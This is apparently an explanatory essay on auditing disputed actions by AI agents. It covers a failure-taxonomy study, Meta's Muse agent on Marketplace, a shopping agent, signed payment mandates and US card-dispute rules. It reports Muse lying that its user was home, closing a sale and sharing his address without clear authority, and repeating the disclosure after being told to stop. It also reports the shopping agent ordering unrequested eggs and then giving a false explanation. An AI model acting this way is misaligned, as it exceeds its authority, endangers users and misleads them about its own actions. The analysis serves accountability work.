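The traveler's dispute could fit either of the first two categories. If she meant "the cheapest nonstop" and gave the agent no way to know it, her intent was under-specified. If she mentioned in the same conversation that she can't stand connections, the agent misread her.

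The percentages Barke and colleagues report work out to 21 runs with missing information, 13 with a misread intention and 41 in which the agent departed from its directions or plan. All 21 runs with missing information came from two of the four groups, retail service and cloud incidents, so these figures don't show how common each cause is in general.

Three annotators labeled 30 of the runs independently, and Barke and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

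κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two annotators agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The average kappa across pairs of annotators was 0.89. If two annotators would agree by chance 20% of the time, a kappa of 0.89 means they agreed in about 91% of cases.

Auditors of a disputed booking probably won't agree as closely as the annotators did, because the annotators knew that every run had failed, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether booking A was a failure. The kappa also covers all nine causes together, so it doesn't show how reliably the annotators told missing information from misread intentions. The distinction between those two causes isn't perfectly clear in the paper either, because another passage describes misalignment as forming the wrong plan from the *correct* intent.

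Their automated diagnostic tool checks each step against requirements derived from the instruction, the rules and the run up to that point, and logs each violation with the evidence for it. This approach is worth copying because later events can't create a requirement for an earlier step. However, the language model that makes the final diagnosis sees the whole run, so it may still be biased by hindsight.

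### Muse and the keyboard

In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new AI agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Grantham-Philips (2026) described what happened in the Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. Muse accepted an offer for a keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse told him that Robb was there, but Robb was not there and knew nothing about the sale.

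Some details of the record come only from the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly. The keyboard's listed price was CA$15, and Muse accepted $10. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, along with pickup times and payment options, and had asked for replies that were "short, casual, and human". When Muse requested permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" rather than "Allow One Time".

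Two of Muse's acts were clearly unauthorized. Muse made false statements about where Robb was, which his request for replies that sound human didn't authorize. For another item, according to Grantham-Philips, Muse suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged.

It is harder to tell whether Robb authorized the sale itself, because a reasonable assistant could have understood the job as either answering buyers and bringing any offers to Robb, or completing the sale, including the price and the pickup. The pickup times and payment options fit the second reading slightly better. "Allow Always" doesn't settle which reading is right, because it removes the need to ask each time without making clear which acts Robb was allowing.

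Whether Muse could give out the address also depends largely on whether it had authority to close the sale. Robb had evidently agreed that some buyer would receive the pickup address, since it is useless otherwise. If Muse had authority to close the sale, telling the buyer where to come was part of doing so. Without that authority, there was no agreed pickup and no reason to send anyone to Robb's home.

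Robb's earlier Marketplace messages might show whether he usually accepts two-thirds of the asking price and when he gives out his address. Meta's public comments are less useful because they are about other users. David Singleton of the Muse team said that similar reports had always turned out to involve Muse following instructions and correctly asking permission (Constantin 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about this sale until the buyer was already there.

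The auditor should wait until this point to consider what Robb said afterwards. Robb traced the disclosure to the "always allow" permissions, but said he had expected Muse to check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer. When he said this, he already knew that a stranger had come to his building at night. His statement is good evidence of what he wants now, but weaker evidence of what he had conveyed to Muse beforehand.

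| What Muse did | Was it authorized? |
|---|---|
| Answered buyers' messages | Yes |
| Accepted $10 for the keyboard | Probably not |
| Gave the buyer the address | Probably not, because it depended on the sale |
| Wrote that Robb was home | No |
| Offered another item below his minimum | No |

The two "probably not" findings are debatable. An assistant on its first day who could reach Robb in seconds would most likely have checked with him before sending a stranger to his home over a $10 sale. But if the permission prompt listed "accept offers" among the things Robb was allowing, Muse had authority and Robb had failed to read the screen. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, considered it unclear at the time whether Muse had overstepped its permissions.

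Robb didn't ratify the sale that night either. His account apologized to the buyer and offered to arrange another day, which might read as ratification, but Muse wrote that message too, and an agent can't ratify its own unauthorized act.

Constantin reports that Robb then told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, he also told it to stop sharing his address, then tested it with friends, and Muse gave out the address again. If so, the second disclosure was unauthorized under any interpretation of his instructions. The auditor should recommend separate permissions for answering messages, accepting offers and giving out an address. The failure to follow a direct instruction needs an engineering fix, since better wording wouldn't have prevented it.

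### The eggs

Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes a case that needs much less inference. Matt Smith gave an AI agent a photo of his shopping list. The agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in his online cart, and all 72 eggs were delivered to his house. The list didn't include eggs, so no reading of it supports adding any. If it had, an auditor would have had to judge whether four cartons was a reasonable amount. Here she can stop at the second step and record an execution error.

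The purchase is different because Smith checked out the cart himself. As far as the shop could tell, he had chosen the eggs. But he evidently didn't notice them, so his checkout isn't evidence that he wanted them.

When the user asked why it had added eggs, the agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in his photo. He pointed out that there was no such line, and the agent then said it had added them "without any reason". The first explanation was plausible but false. A language model may have no record of what produced an earlier action, and when asked to explain it, can simply write something that fits the conversation. The second explanation may be no more accurate, since it was also a reply to an unhappy user.

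Muse gave Robb a more detailed account, saying it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to put his address in those replies. This may well be what happened, but the auditor should treat it as a hypothesis and look for support in the logs. For the same reason, an agent's apology isn't an admission that it lacked authority.

Reasoning an agent wrote down before acting is better evidence, because it can't be a response to the complaint. Jones and colleagues use such reasoning to distinguish misread intentions from slips, but they call it an imperfect proxy because what a model writes may not match how it reached its decision.

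### What a signed mandate proves

Better records would settle some of these disputes. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. The retailer may have relied on a general permission that the user approved weeks earlier.

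Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to provide some of the missing links. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records that nobody can alter without detection. The version released in September 2025 has three kinds.

- An *intent mandate* sets out what the agent may buy when the user isn't there to approve the purchase. It contains a description of her request in ordinary language, which the agent writes and she confirms. It can also list permitted sellers and products, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry date.
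- A *cart mandate* records the exact items and price. The seller signs it to guarantee the offer, and the user signs it if she is present.
- A *payment mandate* tells the card network and the bank that an AI agent took part, and whether the user was present.

Suppose the traveler had signed an intent mandate in January with the description "If my flight is cancelled, rebook the cheapest available flight." In March the agent presents it, and the airline signs a cart for A at $120. In a dispute, these records would prove that she approved the description, that nobody has changed it since, and that the airline offered A at that price. They wouldn't show whether she had pictured a flight with two stops, because signing the instruction didn't make it less ambiguous.

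The mandate would still help the auditor with the first step, by preserving what the traveler saw and approved. If it contained a limit of $150, for instance, it would prove that she hadn't authorized B. The auditor could also compare the description with the traveler's original message to check whether the agent had left anything out. A field for refundable tickets might prompt the agent to ask her about them in January.

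A signed cart has the same limitation. If Smith had signed one listing four cartons of eggs, his signature would have proved that the eggs were on his screen, but not that he had asked for them.

### Refunds and disputed payments

A user may not get her money back even if an auditor finds that the agent exceeded its permission. The main US federal rules on disputed payments predate AI shopping agents and cover narrower questions than the auditor does.

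Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But use counts as unauthorized only if someone else used the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder's actions could reasonably lead the seller to believe. If the traveler connects her card to an agent and it buys B against her wishes, the airline can argue that her actions made the purchase look like hers. Treating the agent as a tool wouldn't help her, because the purchase would then be her own.

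The official interpretation of Regulation E, which covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts, addresses a case even closer to this problem. If a consumer gives her card to someone, such as a family member or co-worker, and that person exceeds the authority she gave, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. A bank would probably apply the same reasoning to software, so it is important for a user to notify her bank as soon as she revokes an agent's access.

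Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This wouldn't help with A if the airline flew her as the ticket promised.

The consumer press describes a similar situation in late 2026. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the security company Nametag, warns that banks hold a user responsible for an AI's purchases once she has authorized it to act. According to the article, American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. SiliconANGLE reports that Link, a digital wallet, offers purchase protections for agents, including guaranteed free returns. These are commercial promises, so who qualifies depends on their terms, and a return policy is little help with a flight the user has already taken.

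Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. According to Fortune, the bill would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. It would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the seller's order and the bank's charge, so the buyer of the unwanted shirt would still have to connect them herself.
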